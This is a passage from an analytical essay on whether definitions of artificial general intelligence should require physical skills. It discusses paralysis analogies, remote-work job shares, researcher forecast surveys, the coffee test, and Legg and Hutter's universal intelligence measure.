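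If physical skill were added as an eleventh ability of equal weight, a system with full marks on the other ten and none on this one would have an ordinary average of 91%. On Fourati's measure, which substitutes a tiny value for the zero, it would score about 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues, who share some of his concern, compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Anyone who accepts this can't defend leaving out physical skill by calling it a small part of intelligence. They have to argue that it isn't part of intelligence, or at least that lacking it doesn't hold back the other abilities.

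Some contributors to *Levels of AGI*, including Morris and Legg, have since contributed to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which counts control of a body as a cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. One faculty, "generation", is the ability to produce outputs, and it includes motor control, which they define as controlling "a body or robotic actuators". They place deciding what to do under reasoning and planning instead. They don't cover touch, smell or the perception of temperature in detail, but they acknowledge that all three could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing.

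Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. One faculty, generation, includes both writing and motor control, and the framework doesn't specify how testers should combine the scores within it. In a simple average, excellent writing might make up for having no motor control. So two people can agree that AGI depends only on cognitive ability and still disagree about whether it requires motor control.

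### Work that needs a computer but no body

Under the remote-worker standard, a system must be able to do what a person working from home can do at a computer connected to the internet, such as writing reports, running programs, arguing with suppliers and hiring contractors. This requires much more action than answering questions, since the system has to carry a job through over days or weeks and deal with whatever goes wrong. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, includes a similar requirement in his definition of "powerful AI".

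The remote-worker standard is less artificial than a list of ten abilities, because employers already distinguish work that someone can do from home from work that needs somebody on site. Like Yudkowsky's comparison, it is also fair, because the person and the system have the same means. But a person at a computer can fly a drone or steer a robot arm on the other side of the world, so the standard, taken literally, includes a good deal of physical skill. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, for example, people fetched the ball by remote control and Claude Opus 4.7 could not. Anyone who wants to leave out physical skill has to exclude the remote control of machines.

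*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This avoids having to sort individual tasks, but many of these occupations include some physical work. Architects walk around building sites, for example, and teachers separate fighting children. The requirement leaves open whether the system has to do these physical parts of the job.

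The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) in 2047. These dates are nearly twenty years later than the Metaculus forecast for general AI, even though the Metaculus system has to build a model car and the institute's does not. The forecasters are different people, and the institute surveyed its experts several months before the October 2026 Metaculus forecast. Still, requiring excellence in *every* desk job probably delays the date by far more than dropping the physical jobs brings it forward.

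*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on 240 remote projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animating a video or drawing up architectural plans. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Much more capable models have come out since, so these figures are only a baseline. But they show that a model can do much better on tests of separate abilities than in paid work, even when none of the work is physical. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a different name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and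 more cheaply than people.

### The argument from paralysis

The main argument for the cognitive view is an analogy with people who can't move:

1. Paralysis does not, by itself, make a person less intelligent.
2. What paralysis takes away is the ability to act physically.
3. So the ability to act physically is not part of a person's general intelligence.
4. Machines and people should have to meet the same standard.
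5. So the lack of a body does not, by itself, make a machine less generally intelligent.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the second wrongly treats the means to act and the skill of acting as the same thing. A sailor who became paralysed last year has lost the means, but she may still know how to tie a bowline and when a rope is about to slip. A machine that has never handled rope may know neither. Her case shows that a machine can be intelligent without a body, but not that it can be intelligent without the skill. The Metaculus question about general AI allows for cases like hers, since it requires the skill but not a body.

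Defenders of the argument can choose a better example. Some people are born unable to use their arms or legs and have never been able to tie a knot, yet nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. This largely repairs the second premise. But unlike a machine trained on text, such a person has seen and felt the physical world since birth. Whether thought depends on that kind of experience is a separate dispute. Most people also assume that she would learn to tie knots quickly if she were given working hands, and nobody can assume this of a machine without testing it.

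In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) claim that current language models already have general intelligence. To the objection that these models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated through a speech synthesiser, was no less intelligent for that. This answers the claim that intelligence requires the ability to move. But Hawking developed motor neurone disease at 21, so he had already acquired physical skills before he lost the means to use them. The reply also only removes an objection, and positive evidence that a language model is generally intelligent has to come from what the model can do.

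Another problem is that the paralysis argument also rules out abilities that some of its supporters want to count. Blindness and deafness don't make people less intelligent either, so by the same reasoning visual and auditory processing shouldn't count. Yet they make up 20% of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, and several of the memory and speed tests also require sight or hearing, so Helen Keller could never have scored 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are describing the full range of a typical educated adult's abilities, not setting a minimum for intelligence. That is reasonable, but a typical educated adult also has physical abilities, such as tying shoelaces, so they could no longer use the paralysis argument to leave those out. Burnell and colleagues are more consistent here, since they say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

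The argument also depends on what "general" means in AGI. In people, "general intelligence" refers to mental ability, and the argument is sound enough if AGI is understood the same way. But many people use AGI to mean a system that can do roughly what people can do. A paralysed person, however intelligent, can't do some things that other people can, such as roofing a house. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most human work can therefore accept every premise of the argument and still want to count physical tasks.

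### Whether leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that the cognitive view implicitly favours the mental over the physical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who decides which tasks count also decides which tasks matter. They say that *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks without explaining why, and they find this especially puzzling because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. They add that definitions influence which systems people build.

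"Unexplained" is a little harsh, because Morris and colleagues did offer considerations, though not very good ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave an explicit reason. The point about testing is also only half right. It is easy to see whether a robot has assembled a model car, but much harder to find out why it failed, because the fault may lie in the software, the cameras or the gripper. Wang and colleagues had to rerun puzzles with extra information to learn why GPT-6 Astra failed them, even in a simulation where nothing wears out or breaks. A researcher who wants to compare programs therefore has a practical reason to leave out the hardware.

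Defenders can also say that leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI doesn't imply that it is worthless. A driving test leaves out cooking, for example, without implying that cooking has no value. But governments and companies plan around AGI, so its definition matters more than what a driving test covers. If a company announces that it has built AGI while machines still can't nurse a patient or plaster a wall, some people will conclude that nursing and plastering take no intelligence, and the pay and standing of those who do such work could suffer. A separate name like "Replacement AI" helps prevent this only if people use it.

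The best reply is to accept most of the objection and point out that including physical tasks is a value judgement too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such judgements as flaws, but they want people to make them openly. A defender of the cognitive view can do that by saying what the definition is for. Someone worried about AI systems that write malicious software or take over AI research has good reason to count only cognitive tasks, because people do that work at a computer and a system could do it without handling physical objects. For planning the training of nurses, it makes sense to count physical tasks as well.

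*Levels of AGI* is harder to defend in this way because it is meant to serve many purposes. One of its principles is that tests should use real tasks that people value, whether or not that value is financial. People value a cooked meal and a mended roof at least as much as a short essay, and the paper does not explain why only the essay should count.

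## The view that generality includes physical work

People who count physical work towards AGI usually take "general" to refer to the range of tasks a system can do. Cooking, cleaning, nursing, farming, building and repairing take up a large part of human effort, so a system that can do none of these lacks much of the human range, however good it is at law. On this view, being able to do several kinds of intellectual work doesn't make a system general, just as learning Go doesn't make a chess program general.

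This view concerns what the term "AGI" covers, and it doesn't imply that thought needs a body. Someone who holds it can accept that the expert who cannot tie a knot understands mathematics, and still think that an excellent mind without manual skills should not be called AGI.

One objection is that no single person can do every kind of work that humans do. Few surgeons can plaster a wall, for example. The best answer is that generality depends on what a person or system can learn. Most adults could learn to wash dishes in a restaurant within a day, and many could learn to care for a frail patient within months. A system that cannot learn any manual job lacks an ability that an untrained person has. This answer makes the view more plausible, but it changes the requirement from having a long list of skills to being able to acquire them.

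### Definitions based on jobs

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper on future arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

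This wording includes less physical work than it seems to. Gubrud wrote of replacing human brains, so it arguably excludes work that takes only muscle. If a mine already has remote-controlled diggers, the system needs the skill to operate them but doesn't need hands of its own. But a system that could only advise a pilot would not qualify, because flying takes constant physical correction. A system that couldn't clear a jammed conveyor belt probably wouldn't qualify either, because a fitter needs intelligence as well as hands to do that.

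Gubrud's argument also depends on AI being able to do physical work. He thought that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, and that once machines replaced them, arms production and fighting could go ahead without delay or resistance. If a system wrote brilliant battle plans but left the mining, machining and flying to people, most of those human limits would remain.

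Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, claimed in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could take over most of the tasks people do for pay, as quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). He wanted engineers to get there by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than one special machine per job. This is close to the answer about learning above.

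Nilsson's employment test at first required programs to perform human jobs. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explainer *What is AGI?* (2013), he later required only that they be able to automate those jobs. One reason was that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change also means that machines would not fail the test just because a law kept them out of hospitals.

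Nilsson clearly meant manual jobs to count. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he showed 22 jobs from an American list of more than 1,500 and asked whether machines could do them. The jobs include programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and small engine repairer. At least eight are mainly manual. Several others, such as security guard and tour guide, take little dexterity but require being physically present.

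MIRI suggests making the test precise with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, including the driving part of the exam for a lorry licence. It concedes that this is partly unfair because probably nobody could pass every exam on a long list. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train much faster.

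The best-known physical test of AGI comes from a 2007 prediction by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, that robots would never manage to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The robot starts outside an ordinary home. It must knock or ring, explain itself, and enter when the householder invites it in. Then it has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

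The task takes a lot of common sense. The robot has to avoid the pets and realise when it has knocked on the wrong door. If parts are missing, it needs to know that a drip pot may still work without its top but a percolator won't. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do it in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also think the test would be very hard to cheat, because the only economical way to pass it would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. An unfamiliar kitchen is harder to prepare for than the model car in the Metaculus question, where the developer knows the kit in advance.

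But an example from MIRI should lower confidence in the coffee test. A MIRI writer says that in the 1960s he might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Google then built one using shortcuts he might not have thought of, such as mapping almost every road in great detail beforehand. A company with enough money could perhaps do something similar for coffee by recording thousands of kitchens, and its robot might still be useless at changing a bandage. Failing the test is therefore better evidence than passing it, because a robot that passes may have learned only to make coffee, whereas one that fails lacks something most ten-year-olds could pick up in a week.

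Adams and colleagues proposed the coffee test as a test for *embodied* AGI, one of seven milestones, though it is often quoted as a definition of AGI. Another milestone, a virtual school pupil, receives the classroom as ready-made symbols and does not have to see or move. They describe the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test. The Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay on the state of robotics, likewise treats it as the easier of the two, and as a simple way to sum up complexity and adaptability.

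### Counting "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't distinguish mental from physical work, so it covers jobs such as roofing, but it requires a system to outperform humans at only "most" work. Whether AGI must act physically under this definition therefore depends on how much economically valuable work is physical and how one counts it.

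Suppose a computer-only system outperforms people at every job that can be done entirely from home, but controls no machinery and does no other job. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, provide a way to estimate the share of jobs it could do. They used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations to estimate how much work could continue during the COVID-19 lockdowns. They ruled an occupation out if it met any one of 15 conditions, for example if handling objects was very important or if most workers were outdoors every day. They found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs tend to pay more, so they accounted for 46% of wages.

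If "most" means more than half, the computer-only system fails by both measures, falling 13 percentage points short by jobs but only four by wages. The result also depends on place. In the San Jose area, which includes much of Silicon Valley, the figures are 51% of jobs and 66% of wages, so the same system would pass by both measures. In Las Vegas, where they are 30% and 37%, it would fail by both. Dingel and Neiman put the share of jobs above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. A worldwide count seems fairest because the charter refers to humans in general, and that count would probably be less favourable to the system than the American one.

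The 37% is uncertain. Dingel and Neiman call it an upper bound because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. They count 98% of American teachers as able to work from home, and excluding teachers would lower the total by about six points. But they also ruled out some jobs that don't require hands. They excluded any occupation in which working directly with the public is very important, although a machine could serve some of those customers on a screen. Occupations that failed only one of their conditions held 14% of employment, and working with the public was the condition they most often failed. Even if the system could do all of those jobs, its total would be only 51% of jobs.

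An AI system that can't do physical work gets much more credit if we count tasks instead of jobs, because many physical jobs include paperwork. Plumbers write estimates, nurses update records, and site managers order materials. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study in which AI models generally did better on text-based tasks in construction and maintenance than on skilled legal and IT work. The system gets no credit for these tasks in a count by jobs, because a person still has to do the physical work.

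The effect is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the share of work in jobs that people can do entirely from home, and let *x* be the share of the work in all other jobs that needs only a computer. The system's total is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*x*. With *h* at 37%, it passes the halfway mark once *x* exceeds about 21%. With *h* at 46%, the figure for wages, it needs only about 7%. The following table gives the value of *x* that the system needs under three readings of "most", assuming that all jobs have the same hours and that pay is spread evenly over a worker's tasks:

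| Meaning of "most" | Needed when counting by working time | Needed when counting by wages |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 21% | 7% |
| Two thirds | 47% | 38% |
| 90% | 84% | 81% |

Dingel and Neiman did not estimate *x*. It may well be more than a fifth for a nurse or a shop manager, and it is close to zero for a roofer's helper. The average seems very likely to exceed 7%, but a figure above 80% is hard to believe. A computer-only system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition under the loosest reading of "most", but not if "most" means nearly all.

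Counting by tasks also has a weakness, because a system could do most of the tasks in an economy while nearly every workplace still needed people. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans cites Dario Amodei's remark that if machines take over 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Whether such a system "outperforms humans at most work" depends on whether "work" means tasks or whole jobs, and the charter's definition does not specify which.

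Wages are also an unstable measure. Once machines can draft contracts cheaply, clients will probably pay less for drafting, and a larger share of all wages will go to manual work. A system might then meet the definition at release and fail it ten years later without having become any worse. Fixing the year of comparison would solve this. The Metaculus question about superintelligent AI does so by asking about tasks people could perform in 2021. Wages also leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare at home. This work has economic value, and including it would make the physical share larger.

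Shares of jobs or wages also don't translate directly into output. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably depend on each other. An architect's drawings are worth little if nobody can build the house. A system that did all the office work perfectly might therefore add less to the economy than the 46% share of wages suggests, at least until there were robots to do the physical work.

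*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to using economic value as the standard at all, arguing that it reduces complicated social, scientific and engineering questions to economic measures. The gap between 37% and 46% supports this objection to some extent. Weighting by wages favours the computer-only system because a lawyer earns more than a home health aide, but pay is a poor measure of how much of the human range each job represents. People who include physical work because they care about range would do better to count jobs or working time.

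### What AI researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, uses two standards that are stricter than OpenAI's. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when machines can, unaided, accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both standards include nursing and roofing. "Unaided" also rules out a system that directs a person to do the work. Machines that could do everything except tie knots would meet neither standard as long as somebody's job involved tying knots.

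In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the third of these surveys. Their combined forecasts, with the corresponding 2022 dates for comparison, were as follows:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are three years old and are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but the order of the two dates is still informative. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. AI Impacts remarked that the two questions "as always" got very different answers.

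The framing of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Robotics doesn't explain it, because both definitions include physical work, so robotics should delay both dates. AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the two questions, so nobody had to notice the inconsistency. "Task" may suggest something short and separate, like translating a page, while "occupation" suggests something like a nurse's whole shift, with its lifting and interruptions. AI Impacts also asked about particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, just before asking about all of them, which would have brought manual work to mind. The people who answered the question about tasks may therefore have given physical work less thought than the definition required.

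Another difference is that only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Participants who thought a war or an economic collapse might halt research therefore had a reason to give a later date for full automation, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap.

Part of the gap may also reflect a real difference between an occupation and the tasks listed for it. An occupation can include things the list leaves out, such as taking responsibility for a decision or noticing that a plan no longer makes sense. Researchers may have thought that machines would master each part of a job long before they could do all of it together. That view would be reasonable, and it would apply to accountants as much as to electricians, so it doesn't depend on whether the job is physical.

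The exact dates deserve little weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each participant gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then had to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A date 93 years away probably depends more on those choices than one 24 years away. The combined forecast for full automation also moved 48 years earlier between two surveys only fourteen months apart, which suggests that researchers had no firm view about it.

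To estimate from such surveys how much later AGI would arrive if it had to do physical work, researchers would need a different pair of questions. Both would ask about tasks, or both about occupations, and only one would include physical work.

### How definitions lost the physical world

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". His list mixes mental and physical abilities, with no sign that he thought the difference important. Most definitions today would leave out the physical ones.

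According to Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Folding laundry and turning doorknobs had proved harder for them than advanced mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. After that, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

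If Mitchell is right, people dropped physical work from the goal because it was too hard. *Levels of AGI* gives this some support, since it mentions the slow progress of robotics among its considerations for leaving physical tasks out. But this can't be the whole explanation. Turing separated physical from intellectual capacities in 1950, and Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its intellectual activities in 1965, both well before robotics had had much time to fall short of expectations. The cognitive view and the broader one then coexisted for decades. Mitchell's account therefore explains why the cognitive view became the usual one better than it explains where that view came from.

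Machines' successes have also changed people's idea of general intelligence. MIRI notes that leading AI researchers wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to ultraintelligence. Machines later beat the best human players, and few people now regard chess as a sign of general intelligence. Researchers have therefore played down chess because machines mastered it, after rating physical skill as less important because machines lacked it. Someone who begins to insist on manual skill only after machines have mastered law and mathematics can be suspected of changing the definition to suit a conclusion, as can a company that drops the requirement shortly before announcing AGI.

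Defenders of the cognitive view can reply to Mitchell that a narrower definition may be clearer, whatever people's motives for adopting it. Machines' thinking and manual skill have advanced at very different speeds. If "AGI" requires both, saying that nobody has built it yet could mean that machines still reason badly, or only that they still handle objects badly. Those two situations call for very different preparations, and a definition limited to cognitive tasks at least separates them.

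This is a good argument for measuring the two separately, but a narrow definition can still be unclear. Neither "most cognitive tasks" nor "most economically valuable work" specifies which tasks count or how many are enough. The coffee test involves a lot of physical work, yet it is easy to tell whether the robot has made a cup of coffee. A definition is clear if it names the tasks and the pass mark. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its capacity to learn any task, and its performance on material unlike its training data. They conclude that researchers should pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

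Mitchell points out that some government policies refer to AGI, so its definition could change how they apply. A safety law that applied only to machines able to do most physical work might not cover a computer-only system that could already hack into power stations. This is a serious drawback of the broader definition, but it doesn't show that the definition misuses the word "general". Legislators could avoid the problem by naming the dangerous abilities in the law instead. In everyday use, the qualifier in "weak AGI" answers much of the objection about range, because it indicates that the system need not do physical work. Showing how much physical work the system can do would take a separate scale.

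## Two intermediate views of physical ability

Some people want AGI to involve more than desk work but don't require a machine that can already cook, nurse and build. They might require only that a system be able to use a body if somebody gave it one. Or they might grade physical ability on a separate scale instead of using "AGI" as a single label.

One way to test whether a system could use a body is to give robot arms to the expert who cannot tie a knot and see whether the expert can then tie one. Under this test, as under the Metaculus question about general AI, a system doesn't need to have a body, but it must have the skill to use one.

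### Universal intelligence

The most exact version of this idea comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
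- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
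- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments that a program can describe.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent has two actions and earns a reward whenever it switches from one to the other. Chess and a kitchen are more complex environments. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics prevents a computer from simulating the physical world.

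The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits these four numbers equally well but continues with 58, which few people would predict. The formula likewise assigns simple environments a higher probability than complicated ones.

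The agent and the environment exchange only symbols. If the agent is operating a robot arm, one symbol might mean "close the gripper by a millimetre". Whether the gripper closes, how the rope bends and what the camera then records depend on things outside the agent, so they belong to the environment, μ. Control engineers similarly distinguish a controller from the "plant", the equipment it controls. In this framework, any body is therefore part of the test rather than the agent, so a chatbot and a program from a robotics laboratory would be given the same arm.

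People would take the test under the same conditions. Legg and Hutter say that the agent could be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. A sailor would then have to control the robot arm with keys, and her manual skill would hardly help. She might know exactly where the rope should go and still do badly at first.

### A toy example

Imagine two agents. Clerk is good with information but hopeless with a robot arm. Rigger is slightly worse with information but handles the arm well. All the complexities and rewards in this table are invented:

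| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Clerk's reward | Rigger's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Continuing number series | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Threading a rope through a ring with a simulated robot arm | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.9 |

If these were the only environments, Clerk would score 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 + 0 = 0.138, and Rigger would score 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.9/256 = 0.122. Clerk scores higher despite failing completely with the arm, because even a perfect performance there would add only 1/256, or about 0.004, and Clerk's small advantage with the buttons adds about three times as much.

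Now suppose a shorter program could describe the arm. If that program is 6 bits long, Rigger's score rises to 0.133, still just below Clerk's. If it is 5 bits long, Rigger's score rises to 0.147 and passes Clerk's, even though neither agent has changed.

The invented complexities are far too small. A realistic simulation of an arm, a rope and a ring would probably need a program of many thousands of bits, so failing at that one task would barely lower an AI's score. Arguing a court case is also a very complicated environment with a tiny weight, so this doesn't favour the cognitive view. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, would have a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

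Most of the score comes from simple environments, so failing to control the arm matters mainly as a sign of other possible failures that would lower the score a lot. An agent that can't control an arm may also fail in much simpler environments, such as one where it has to steer a dot to a target while something keeps pushing the dot off course.

Anyone who used the formula to define AGI would have to choose a minimum score. The obvious choice is a typical human's score, but nobody knows what that would be. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

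No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. A tester can estimate the score by generating random programs and testing the agent in the environments they describe. Those environments would almost never include a robot arm, so a tester interested in physical skill would have to add arms deliberately.

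### Who chooses the weights

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is open to doubt, because the razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit the evidence, and it doesn't follow that simple environments are the best test of ability. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent often has to rely on good assumptions where its experience gives no guidance, so a test should reward it for making them. That makes sense for an agent that could face any environment, but a shipyard that wants a system to splice its ropes already knows which environment the system will face.

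Even people who accept the razor have to choose a reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. Those bits hardly matter for a file of a trillion bits, but they can matter a great deal for Υ, because every bit doubles or halves a weight.

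Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. For any version of AIXI, there is another machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to 0, while some other agents score close to 1. The proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward after any other. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

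Someone could use the same method to choose a reference machine that gives the robot arm nearly all the weight, or almost none. The disagreement about whether physical work should count would then become a disagreement about which reference machine to use.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a natural one. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another produced no stable ranking. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

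These results show that the score is never neutral, but nobody has established whether sensible choices of machine would rank real systems very differently. The objection also applies only to the weights. A tester can still lend systems a range of bodies, publish the list of tasks and state how much each counts, as long as nobody claims that the list follows from mathematics.

### Whether software can be judged apart from hardware

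The idea of lending an agent a body assumes that the agent stays the same whichever body it controls. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) calls this assumption "computational dualism", by analogy with Descartes's separation of mind and body. He argues that the concept of intelligent software is flawed, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it.

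Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, expresses the argument with three functions. The hardware, f2, turns the software, f1, into behaviour. The environment, f3, which includes the people who judge the result, turns that behaviour into success or failure. The outcome is therefore f3(f2(f1)). Changing f2 or f3 can change the outcome even if f1 stays the same, so Bennett considers claims about the outcome based on f1 alone pointless. In support, he cites Leike and Hutter's result that the choice of reference machine can make any software look optimal.

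The objection is particularly strong for physical work, where timing matters. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so the rope does not move while the agent thinks, but a real rope would keep slipping. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a model that needs only 5 milliseconds to choose an action but whose input has spent 100 milliseconds in a queue. The action may then be useless, although the same software might have caught the rope with better communications.

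Defenders of universal intelligence can reply that π is a rule linking histories to actions, not software in Bennett's sense. It therefore already describes behaviour, and the computer that produces the behaviour counts as part of the agent. The robot body and the judges belong to μ, which the formula varies. A tester can also change only the program and keep the same computer and arm. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from the program, at least for that arm. Testing with several arms would show how far the result generalises.

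Timing is harder to deal with. A simulation can let the rope slip every millisecond, whether or not the agent has responded. But then the same program is a better agent on a faster computer, which is close to what Bennett says.

Bennett proposes judging the whole system instead. A body, an environment and a set of goals together make up a task, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. Suppose completing a task in the toy example means earning at least 0.7. Clerk completes the buttons and the number series, while Rigger completes the buttons and the rope. Neither can complete every task the other can, so the rule doesn't rank them. This approach avoids arbitrary weights, but it would leave many pairs of systems unranked.

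Even if only whole systems have abilities, so that lending Clerk an arm creates a new system, it is still meaningful to ask whether Clerk could use the arm. People answer similar questions all the time. A shipyard that hires a crane driver predicts how she will do with its crane from how she did with others. The prediction is about her and the crane together, but it is still useful, and so is a prediction about a program and an arm. Bennett's argument is still a good reason to distrust claims about software that nobody has connected to anything.

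### How much practice to allow

A system with new arms will probably be clumsy at first, as a person would be, so its result depends on when the test begins and ends. Legg and Hutter illustrate the general problem with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. The other explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 every turn. The fast starter leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer draws level at turn 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. If the first 80 turns didn't count, the explorer would lead from the start.

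Legg and Hutter deal with this by making the environment determine how much early success is worth. An arm that gives most of its reward in the first hour and an identical arm that gives it over a year count as two environments. This is tidy, but it leaves the decision about practice to whoever writes or weights the environments.

For real systems, even the amount of practice is hard to define. A week in a fast simulation may contain years of attempts, and a company can let a thousand robots practise at once and pool what they learn. Developers might also retrain the system on recordings of people tying knots. Success could then show that they can build a system with the skill without showing that the original system could have learned it.

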